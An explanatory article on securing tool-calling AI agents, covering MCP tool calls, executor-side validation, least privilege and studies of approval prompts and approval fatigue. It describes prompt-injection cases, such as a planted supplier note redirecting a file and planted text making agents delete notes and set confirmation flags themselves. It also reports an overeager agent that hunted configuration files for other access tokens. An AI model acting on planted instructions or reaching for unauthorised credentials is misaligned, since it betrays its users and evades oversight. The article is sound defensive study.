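# Security boundaries for tool-calling AI agents: user approval, executor-side validation and least privilege

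## What happens between a model's request and the action, and where can it be checked?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with other software. The model produces only text. When a task requires a file search, an email or a change to a database, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives the values to use with it (the call's *arguments*). Other software reads the request and performs the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 such tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that make changes rather than only read data.

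A tool call can delete data, send a document to the wrong person or move money, so an agent's designer has to decide where to check it. A person can approve each call, a second model can evaluate it, the code that executes it can validate it, or the designer can limit what the agent can reach.

### The path of a tool call

For example, an office agent might have three tools. `search_files(pattern, folder)` returns matching passages from the files in a folder, `send_file(path, recipient)` emails a file, and `delete_record(id)` removes an entry from the accounts database. An employee asks the agent to send the company's auditor the invoice totals for 2026. The invoice folder contains a file of totals, the invoices themselves and a note from a supplier. Someone has added a paragraph to the note asking AI assistants to send a different file to a different address.

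The *host* is the application that runs the model, shows prompts to the user and forwards tool calls. It gives the model the employee's request together with the name, description and argument format of each tool. The model writes a call to `search_files`. The host passes this to the *executor*, the code that receives a tool call and performs the action, either inside the host or on a separate server. The executor opens the folder using some credential, such as an access token or the account under which the server runs, and returns what it found. The host then adds the result to the text that the model reads next. At this point the supplier's note enters, in the same stream of text as the employee's request. The model goes on to write a second call, and if all goes well it looks like this:

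```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_file",
    "arguments": {
      "path": "invoices/2026/totals.csv",
      "recipient": "auditor@example.com"
    }
  }
}
```

The call above uses the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting hosts to servers that offer tools. According to the specification page *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a real request also carries metadata about the protocol version and the client software. The required fields do not include the employee's sentence. Since the version of 28 July 2026, each call has been a single self-contained request that any copy of the server can handle (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). An executor that receives the call above has a file path and an address, but no evidence that anybody asked for the file to be sent to that address.

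A harmful call has the same form. If the path led to the payroll file and the address belonged to a stranger, the request would still be valid JSON, name a real tool, and give both arguments as text strings, as the tool's format requires.

### Four causes of a harmful call

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission system in the company's coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

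The agent may be *overeager*, meaning that it correctly identifies the user's goal but takes a step towards it that the user would not have approved. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The office agent would do something similar if it called `delete_record` on a duplicate invoice that made the totals wrong.

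The agent may make an *honest mistake* about what an action will affect. In another case from the log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else. The equivalent in the office is sending a file of totals to last year's auditor.

The supplier's note is a case of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Finally, a *misaligned* model may pursue a goal of its own. When its Claude 4.6 models were current, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release.

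As Anthropic points out, blocking the call prevents the harm whichever of these produced it. However, some of them test the check harder than others. A model that has confused two auditors doesn't search for wording that will get past a filter, but an attacker may, and may try something new after each failure.

The best public measurement of how often injection succeeds comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Each participant controlled part of one outside source, such as an email or a file, and had to make the model carry out a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, show no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, the goal was to make an assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary it gave the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI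 Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2% of the time. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.82% in the scenarios closest to the office agent, where the model used tools for tasks such as shopping, finance and health care.

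Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve in a single turn, because participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew the exact call they had to produce, which a real attacker seldom does, and because most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. But the rates count only attacks that the agent also concealed, which lowers them. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, about twice its official score, and a leaked payroll file harms a company whether or not the agent mentions the leak. The rates are also per attempt, and for every model, successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

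Newer models do better, though unevenly. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) gives July results in which attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic itself found no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. On *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes models as old as Claude 3 Haiku, 19.6% of attack runs succeeded on average. The success rate evidently depends a great deal on the model and the attacker. Schneier thinks prevention is impossible in the general case, even as developers get much better at blocking particular attacks.

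### What counts as a security boundary

A *security boundary* is a check that still holds when an attacker has chosen what the model writes. We can test whether a safeguard qualifies by assuming the attacker dictates the next tool call character for character and asking what would stop it.

Suppose the office agent's *system prompt*, the text that the host places before every conversation, tells the model not to send files to anyone but the auditor. This instruction works only by influencing what the model writes, so it has no effect once the attacker controls what the model writes. A list of permitted recipients in the executor's code still applies, because the code checks the address against the list regardless of where the address came from.

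A well-trained model may obey the instruction nearly every time, but other defences can't rely on that as they could on a guarantee. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison with hardware. Processors can mark a region of memory as data and will then never run its contents as a program. Other defences can rely on this because it has no exceptions. A model's training or instructions work only with some probability, which changes with the input, and the attacker partly controls the input. If a check correctly refuses 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases where it fails. The developer Willison (2026) makes a similar point about 6,000 injection attempts that all failed. He argues that they do not rule out success by someone with a better method, and he would still not put into production a system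 where an injection could do irreversible damage.

The designer also cannot simply tell the model to ignore any instruction it finds in a file, because, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, agents need to take direction from what they read. Tool documentation is meant to change how a model behaves, and an agent that summarises one issue in a bug tracker may rightly go on to a second issue that the first depends on. If a file in the invoice folder points to another spreadsheet for the final totals, the office agent should follow that pointer, but not the supplier's paragraph. Both reach the model as text in a tool result. They differ in where they came from and how much they would change the task, and the model cannot reliably establish either from the text alone.

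A system prompt is worth writing because it can make overeager and mistaken calls less frequent, but it may not stop someone who is trying to get round it. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar limit in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They noted that many computers of the time had features to prevent mistakes but none to stop a determined user. They thought such features might well make accidents rare, but that it would be wrong to claim they provided any security.

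### The confused deputy

The executor's credential raises a problem much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code) from a system directory called SYSX and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to the file, then let it overwrite the billing records.

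Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none of them works. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one was added. It could refuse to write anywhere in the directory, but some users were allowed to write there. Hardy concludes that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who had started it and the licence from the staff, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. The staff added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy prefers the *capability*, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and grants permission to use it. To get debugging output, a user passes the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without a capability for the billing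 file cannot direct the output there.

The office agent can be tricked in the same way. Its executor holds the company's credential for files and mail, so the mail server receives a valid credential whether the wording of a call came from the employee or from the supplier's note. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content gains the user's authority. On their account, the system must check that the agent holds a credential, and also that this particular action has the right person's authority and falls within the task that person delegated.

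The agent's case is harder than that of Hardy's compiler. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output in separate pieces of code, so an engineer could in principle attach the right authority to each. A language model mixes the employee's and the supplier's input before it produces the call, and the finished JSON doesn't record which of them supplied the recipient. The MCP specification warns server developers against one form of the error. Its page on tools describes an identifier that a server gives out, such as one for a shopping basket, as "a name, not a capability", and advises servers that authenticate their callers to check the caller's authorization on every call that uses it. The same check should apply to the `id` in `delete_record`, because knowing a record's number doesn't prove a right to delete it.

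### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder describe eight design principles for protection mechanisms, which they present as warnings rather than absolute rules. Three of the principles apply directly to tool calls.

*Least privilege* means that every program and every user should have only the authority that the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it helps whatever caused the harmful call. The auditor's request requires the agent to read one folder and send one file to one address. It does not require `delete_record`, and if the agent's credential cannot delete records, text in a supplier's note cannot change that. The principle is harder to apply to agents than to phone apps. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an app's developer can declare its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed job, but nobody can say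 what an agent needs until the user has described the task.

Under *complete mediation*, the system checks every access to every object for authority. A check on `send_file` therefore protects little if the agent can also send mail from a general command line. Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An "always allow" button in an agent's host stores such a result. The user who pressed it when the agent sent the totals to the auditor has in effect approved every later call that the rule matches, including calls with arguments nobody had thought of.

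Under the principle of *fail-safe defaults*, a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, because people notice when access is wrongly refused but often don't notice when it is wrongly allowed. If the executor has a list of permitted recipients and the auditor's new address is missing, the agent cannot send the file, the employee complains and someone corrects the list. If the executor instead has a list of forbidden recipients and the attacker's address is missing, the file goes out, and in normal use nobody notices. For the same reason, an executor should *fail closed*, meaning it refuses the action when it cannot make a required check, for instance because the server that holds the list is down.

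Smith (2012) concluded in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that least privilege had become standard in the profession, while complete mediation had not been widely adopted.

### Five places for a check

Complete mediation requires a point through which every action passes, and Surapani and colleagues argue that this should be the moment the agent invokes the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues agree that such a point is necessary but doubt that the tool call always carries enough meaning to judge the action. They give the example of an agent that operates a web browser by clicks and keystrokes, where a rule about clicks cannot express a ban on sending payroll data. Under the MCP specification, servers *must* validate all tool inputs and implement access controls, while hosts *should* ask the user to confirm sensitive operations.

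Checking is difficult at all these places because the relevant information is scattered. The employee knows what she meant, but the approval prompt (the dialog that holds a call until a person allows or refuses it) may show her only a path and an address. People who answer many such prompts also come to read them less closely. The executor can look up what the path leads to but has no record of what she meant. A sandbox works at a still lower level, through operating-system or virtual-machine limits on the files, network and processes that a program can reach.

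| Place of the check | Information available there | Information missing there |
|---|---|---|
| Person, at an approval prompt | Their own intention; the tool name and arguments, as far as the host displays them | The content that led the model to write the call; what a path or record number refers to, unless the host looks it up |
| Second model | Whatever the host passes on; in Anthropic's system, the user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Anything the user meant and did not write; in Anthropic's system, also the tool results |
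| Executor | The exact arguments; the current state of the files and records they name | The user's request; whether the user or a planted note supplied the values |
| Credentials, at the service that holds the data | The account, the operation and the object | The task, and whether a permitted operation serves it |
| Sandbox | The files a program opens, its network connections and the processes it starts | The purpose of an action; whether data bound for a permitted destination ought to go there |

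## Is anyone asked before a destructive call runs?

Suppose the office agent decides that invoice 4471 duplicates another and writes a call to `delete_record`. This is a *destructive call*, meaning one that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, so `send_file` is destructive too. MCP software can ask a person about the call at two points. The host can hold the call at an approval prompt, or it can forward the call to the server that offers the tool, which can then ask the user before acting. The protocol calls this second option *elicitation*. If neither the host nor the server asks, the record is deleted before the employee knows about the call.

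### What the specification requires of hosts

The current Model Context Protocol text on tools says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call. Hosts SHOULD also ask the user for confirmation and show a call's arguments before sending it. In the convention the specification follows, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, while an absolute requirement is marked MUST. A host with such a reason can therefore forward every call without asking and still comply.

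The overview of the previous revision, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), contains a stricter-sounding but non-binding rule: "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The "must" is in lower case, and the overview makes such words binding only in capitals. According to the overview, MCP also cannot enforce its consent principles at the protocol level. A tool call has no field to show whether anyone approved it, so a server can't determine whether the host asked the user. The Model Context Protocol maintainers plan their next revision for 30 March 2027, and the recommendation will presumably stand until then.

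### How a server asks through the host

Elicitation gives the server its own way to reach the user. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), a server that wants an answer first responds to the call with a request for input. For the duplicate invoice, the response could look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
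    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_delete": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Delete record 4471 (supplier invoice, March 2026)? This cannot be undone.",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "delete": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["delete"]
          }
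        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "opaque string set by the server"
  }
}
```

The host shows the question, and the user can accept, decline or dismiss it. The host then resends the whole call under a new `id`, with the answer in `inputResponses` and the `requestState` string unchanged. The string lets any copy of the server resume the exchange without having stored anything. Because the string passes through the host, the server must assume an attacker may have altered it, and must protect it cryptographically if it affects authorization. The specification also recommends giving the string a short expiry time and tying it to the user and the particular call, so that nobody can use an approval for invoice 4471 to delete invoice 4472.

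According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), this exchange replaced an older one in which servers sent questions to the host unprompted. GitHub (2026) expects more remote servers to support elicitation as a result.

A server can often write a better confirmation question than the host, because it can look up what an ID such as "record 4471" refers to, but the host has to relay the question to the user. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires a host that supports such questions to declare this with every request, and forbids servers from sending them to a host that hasn't.

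The server then has to decide alone. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) partly covers this case by requiring the server to return an error if handling a request *requires* a capability that the host has not declared. The official Ruby toolkit follows this rule, according to its documentation in Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*. However, the specification lets each server's developer decide whether deleting a record requires asking the user, so a server whose developer makes the question optional can delete the record without asking and still comply.

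### What annotations can do

A server can also describe its tools in advance with *annotations*. The two that matter most for approval are `readOnlyHint: true`, which marks a tool that changes nothing, and `destructiveHint: false`, which marks one whose changes destroy nothing. A tool with no annotations counts as potentially destructive. If a host follows this default, an annotation can only remove a prompt the host would otherwise have shown, so a false annotation is dangerous.

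In a March post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers point out that a server can annotate a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. Hosts must therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but the maintainers write that most hosts trust a server because the user installed it. Anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox. The protocol's interest group on annotations still lists how annotations relate to human approval as an open question.

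### What servers do by default

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined source code to determine whether servers or hosts, under default settings, require a person to respond before a destructive call runs. They assume that the server and host are honest, but that an injection or a misread task may lead the model to write a destructive call the user did not intend.

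For servers, the researchers started from the 29,242 GitHub repositories in the official MCP registry. Excluding archived projects, copies of other projects and other programming languages left 17,554 public repositories in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They took the 200 with the most stars and 800 of the rest at random. A program found 16,711 tools in these repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, based on signs such as "delete" or "send" in a tool's name. The researchers set aside 100 flagged tools that they had used to develop the program and drew 366 from the remainder. Two language models from different developers reviewed the code, classified each tool as destructive or not, and assigned it to one of five tiers according to how it confirms an action. After a third model settled disagreements, 269 of the 366 tools were classified as destructive.

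The models' labels matched human labels more often on a tool's tier than on whether it was destructive. Two people labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models on the tier of 58. On whether a tool was destructive, they agreed with the models on 51 of the 56 tools they felt sure about. In all five disagreements, the models had labelled an action destructive that the people thought reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Correcting for this would remove about 12% of the tools labelled destructive. The researchers also edited the confirmation code or annotations of 20 tools so that each had a known tier, left four unchanged, and wrote 30 artificial servers. The models assigned all of them to the correct tier.

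| Tier | What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of all destructive tools (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | 70% (43–88) |
| T1 | Marks the tool as destructive in an annotation, but never asks | 20% (6.1–44) |
| T2 | Demands a confirmation argument or token that the model can supply | 8.9% (4.4–16) |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise goes ahead | 0.2% |
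| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools, those in T0 and T1, therefore have no server-side confirmation (95% CI 82 to 95). This total is more certain than the split between the two tiers. The researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and found that their flagging program had missed 83% of the destructive ones, so the estimate depends heavily on this audit. The share of tools with a confirmation that the model can supply falls from 28% among flagged tools to 8.9% once the missed tools are added. The total, however, stays between 87% and 91% when any one of the 17 repositories with missed tools is left out.

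Elicitation is rare, and most tools that use it can run without the user's answer. Yao and colleagues read all 36 repositories in the sample that mention elicitation and found 168 tools, in 19 repositories, that ask the user by default before a destructive action. If the host cannot relay the question, 38 of these tools refuse, 30 go ahead, and 100 accept a confirmation flag from the model instead. Some server authors say they expect the host to ask. For example, the documentation for a server that controls the mapping program QGIS says the server skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

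### What hosts do by default

Most of the 41 popular open-source hosts that Yao and colleagues examined do not ask anyone before running a destructive call. The hosts were 25 applications, such as coding assistants and chat programs, and 16 software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for building agents. An AI coding agent traced the path of an ordinary MCP call through each host's code in a fresh installation. A second agent from another vendor repeated the trace for 20 of the hosts and reached the same result each time.

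Of the 41 hosts, 32 have no approval step by default: all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications, including Cline, Goose, LibreChat and n8n. Seven other applications, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, ask for approval before ordinary calls. Codex CLI uses the tool's annotations to determine whether to ask, and Qwen Code uses a classifier. In the other 39 hosts, marking a tool as destructive changes nothing, because the seven that ask would do so anyway and the other 32 ignore the mark.

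An earlier survey by Majeed and others, which Yao and colleagues cite, found a blocking approval step in 37.2% of MCP client applications on GitHub. The share here is similar, at nine of 25 applications (36%), if Qwen Code's classifier counts as a blocking approval step.

It may be reasonable for an SDK to omit a default approval prompt and leave the decision to developers, since its makers cannot know what they will build. Twelve of the 16 SDKs offer either an approval option or a hook where the developer can add one. But developers have to know that approval is off, and they have little reason to check if the SDK forwards calls without a warning.

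### Why a confirmation flag is no confirmation

If `delete_record` had a second argument, `confirm`, and refused to run unless it was `true`, that would not show that a user had approved the deletion, because the model writes the arguments. An attacker who can dictate the next tool call can also dictate `confirm: true`. The answer to an elicitation request, by contrast, arrives in `inputResponses`, which the host fills in.

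Yao and colleagues tested this with a small server that kept a list of notes in memory. The user asked an agent to list the notes and delete one called "old draft". The tool that listed them also returned a planted instruction to delete a second note, about tax records. The researchers worded the instruction in four ways, for example as a message from the owner or as an error report, and ran each version five times through each of four SDKs. They did this under three conditions:

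- The tool had an annotation and no other safeguard.
- The tool required a confirmation flag, which the planted text did not mention.
- The tool required the flag, and the planted text named it.

This gave 240 runs for each of five low-cost models. Four of the models deleted the second note in 479 of their 960 runs. When the tool had only an annotation, all 180 attempts to delete the note succeeded. When it had a flag that the planted text did not mention, 127 of 169 attempts succeeded, because the tool's description and refusal message both named the flag and the models set it themselves. When the planted text named the flag, 172 of 175 succeeded. The flag therefore stopped about a quarter of attempts when the planted text did not name it, but almost none when it did. Anyone who can read the tool's description can learn the flag's name.

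The fifth model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never attempted the planted deletion. But in 135 of its 160 runs with the flag, it set `confirm` to `true` on its first call to delete the note the user had asked it to delete. It did this before the server asked for confirmation and without asking the user. So even when the model is doing what the user wants, the flag isn't evidence that a person confirmed the call.

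The rate of 479 deletions in 960 runs should not be assumed to hold for stronger models. Among these four models, the count ranged from 10 of 240 runs for Gemma 4 26B-A4B to 215 for GPT-4o-mini, and attacks succeeded far less often against the frontier models in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues report. The count varied little by SDK, from 105 to 126 deletions. A stronger model would attempt fewer deletions, but these SDKs' default settings, with only an annotation on the tool, would not stop the ones it did attempt.

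When the researchers ran Crush and Codex CLI interactively on the ordinary version of the task, the host showed a dialog before any call reached the server, and cancelling it prevented the call. When they ran Codex CLI without a user present, it failed closed, refusing every call because no one could approve it.

### How often neither side asks

Whether the user is asked before a destructive call runs depends on the server and the host. One database server in the registry uses elicitation to ask before it deletes a database, but goes ahead without asking if the host does not support elicitation. By default, LibreChat and the OpenAI Agents SDK neither relay such questions nor prompt before MCP calls, so a user who connects the server to either of them will not be asked before it deletes a database.

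Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and weighted the tools to correct for how they had sampled them. A call would run with no enforced approval in 60.7% of pairs for the 25 applications and 74.9% for all 41 hosts. Across the applications, the host prompts for approval in 31.9% of pairs, while the server requests it in only about 3%, through elicitation or a separate channel such as a web page.

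The result depends on which hosts are included. When the researchers added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the share for applications fell to 47.5%. This is about what we would expect if the seven required approval for almost every pair, though the researchers judged them from documentation because they could not read the code. Every host also counts equally, however many people use it. And users change the defaults, by switching approval on or choosing "always allow". The 60.7% therefore describes default settings, and the share of real deletions that run without approval could be higher or lower.

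### Which defaults would close the gap

The researchers also calculated what would happen if only one side changed its defaults. The table gives their results for the 25 open-source applications. The last column covers tools that the program had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, so it shows how often users would see unnecessary questions.

| Default behaviour | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs the server refuses because the host cannot relay its question | Non-destructive pairs in which the user is asked |
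|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless an annotation marks the tool read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Having every host relay elicitation requests would barely help, because most destructive tools never send one. This calculation assumes that the servers don't change. If more of them start sending requests, as GitHub expects, host support will matter more. If every destructive tool sent a request and every host relayed it, then under the pairing rules no call would run unapproved or be refused because there was no way to request approval.

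Prompting by default has by far the largest effect of any change to hosts alone, and hosts need only apply the specification's assumption about unannotated tools. The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools that are annotated as read-only or non-destructive and have no confirmation step of their own. Including the tools that the flagging program missed raises this share to at least 10.6% across all hosts.

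Even that figure may be too optimistic, because if most hosts adopted the policy, a tool author whose users complained about prompts could remove them by marking the tool as safe. A stricter host could skip the prompt only for tools marked read-only. This would catch tools wrongly marked non-destructive, but would add still more prompts. The policy already takes more of the user's attention, since it asks the user a question in 82.6% of non-destructive pairs, up from 32.5%.

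If servers refused whenever they could not get an answer, no destructive call would run unapproved, but the applications would lose most of their destructive tools. Some refusals would also be pointless. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the host prompts and the user approves, but the server refuses because it cannot see the approval. Yao and colleagues suggest that the specification should let a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that a server need refuse only when nobody has asked the user. The server would still have to trust this declaration. For now, they advise developers to configure approval in the application itself, because the tools it connects to seldom provide any.

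## Do people catch a dangerous call when they are asked?

Suppose the employee's host does ask about invoice 4471. The prompt protects the record only if she refuses when she should. She may already have allowed forty harmless calls that morning to open folders and search spreadsheets.

### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in users' attention when they are asked to approve many calls, most of them harmless. It is a form of *habituation*, in which people respond less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. Clicking "allow" lets the work continue at once, while reading the command first takes several seconds and nearly always ends in the same click. After enough repetitions, the user may react to the sight of the dialog without taking in its text, and so miss a dangerous call that appears in the same dialog as the harmless ones.

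Long before AI agents, security researchers knew that people can miss warnings. Older Android phones listed an app's permissions before installing it, and Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that users often overlooked or misunderstood the list. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that people's responses to browser warnings depended a good deal on the warning's design. The numbers from these studies would not carry over to agents, because a phone user saw one list per app, whereas an agent's user may answer hundreds of prompts a day, each about a command that a model has just written.

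In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle an agent's permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One developer they interviewed said that reading every request defeated the purpose of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

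Skimming would do little harm if people slowed down for dangerous calls. In the same survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. Testing whether they do requires showing a dangerous call to people who aren't expecting one.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested this. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered the agent's permission prompts. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study was examining. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving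 the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which a second model decides whether a call may run, on the same commands. This classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Both caught 137 commands, and neither caught the remaining 110.

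| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. A person who saw only a few prompts a day might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

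Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect from approval fatigue. But fatigue that builds up during a session cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session. Some testers may already have been used to clicking through prompts. Others may not have understood what the command would do, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

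The fall also weakens the prompt as a security boundary. The host enforces a refusal whatever the model writes next, but an attacker who dictates the model's calls also controls their timing, and can delay the harmful call until the user has approved a long run of harmless ones.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

Anthropic makes the classifier, commissioned the comparison, and used the result to support turning auto mode on by default. It has not published the list of commands, so outsiders cannot check whether they were easy for the classifier. It also does not report how many harmless calls the classifier or the testers refused in the experiment. That number matters because a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%.

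The testers may have caught fewer dangerous calls than developers would at work. They had no files of their own to lose, and the vendor was paying them to complete coding tasks. If they suspected that nothing real was at stake, they had little reason to study a command. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more closely, and the 13.6% catch rate would then be too low.

On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The dangerous command was also obvious, and it may not have fitted the surrounding work, because the study changed only the text of a prompt. Real harmful calls are often more plausible. The office agent would have a reason for deleting invoice 4471, and the employee might find it convincing. We can't tell from the experiment which of these influences was stronger.

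Each tester saw only one dangerous command, which helped because anyone who had spotted one would have watched for another. But it also means that the figures for early and late prompts come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the position of the command at random. If it didn't, testers who click quickly may be overrepresented among those who saw the command late, because they get through more prompts. That could produce some of the decline. The overall rate is more reliable, since with 1,053 testers the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way.

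There is some evidence from people's own projects, though this too is from Anthropic. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have done so to suit the work. The percentages are also a poor guide to ordinary use because all the sessions had been flagged. Still, they make it harder to attribute the experimental result entirely to an artificial setting.

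### Why a high approval rate does not prove inattention

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the August post. Anthropic gave the figure as 93% in its March post on auto mode and has not explained the difference. The company takes the high rate to suggest that many users click by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

The approval rate is weak evidence of whether people catch dangerous calls, because almost all calls deserve approval. Suppose that one call in 2,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer, who refuses only the dangerous calls, approves 99.95% of prompts, while someone who approves everything without reading approves 100%. Real users approve 97%, so they refuse sixty times as many calls as the perfect reviewer, presumably because they often want the agent to do something else. The rate does not show whether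 the dangerous calls are among those they refuse.

The comparison with plans has a similar problem. A plan gives a user more to disagree with than a command to list a folder does, because it sets out a whole approach and she can reject it if she prefers another. Users may also have good reason to concentrate on the plan. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they oversee agents by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. A developer who has gone through a plan closely may spend less time on each command that carries it out, and she would look careless if judged by her approval rate.

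Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth. Reviewers of human-written changes in the same projects did not become more lenient over the period. Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this pattern, but they did not measure the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more and comment less.

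To measure vigilance, then, researchers need calls that they already know to be dangerous, as in the experiment with the 1,053 testers. Its catch rate can be combined with an assumed workload to estimate how many dangerous calls get through:

approved dangerous calls = prompts × share that are dangerous × (1 − catch rate)

A developer who answers 200 prompts a day sees 20,000 in 100 working days. If one in 2,000 is dangerous, as assumed above, she sees ten dangerous prompts. At a catch rate of 13.6%, she approves about 8.6 of them on average, and if each catch is independent, there is a 23% chance that she catches none. She would approve 8.3 at the catch rate measured early in a session and 9.5 at the rate measured after 50 prompts. The assumed share of dangerous calls could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the number approved would change in proportion.

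### Studies by other researchers

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with coding prompts, but several have tested how well people oversee an agent.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, to complete with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In the hiring task, for example, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking. The researchers then asked neutral questions about whether anything had seemed unusual. Among participants who had seen only a general notice at the start, 8.6% said they had noticed something or were unsure. The share was 20.0% among those who saw a reminder beside every reply and 25.0% among those who got an alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious.

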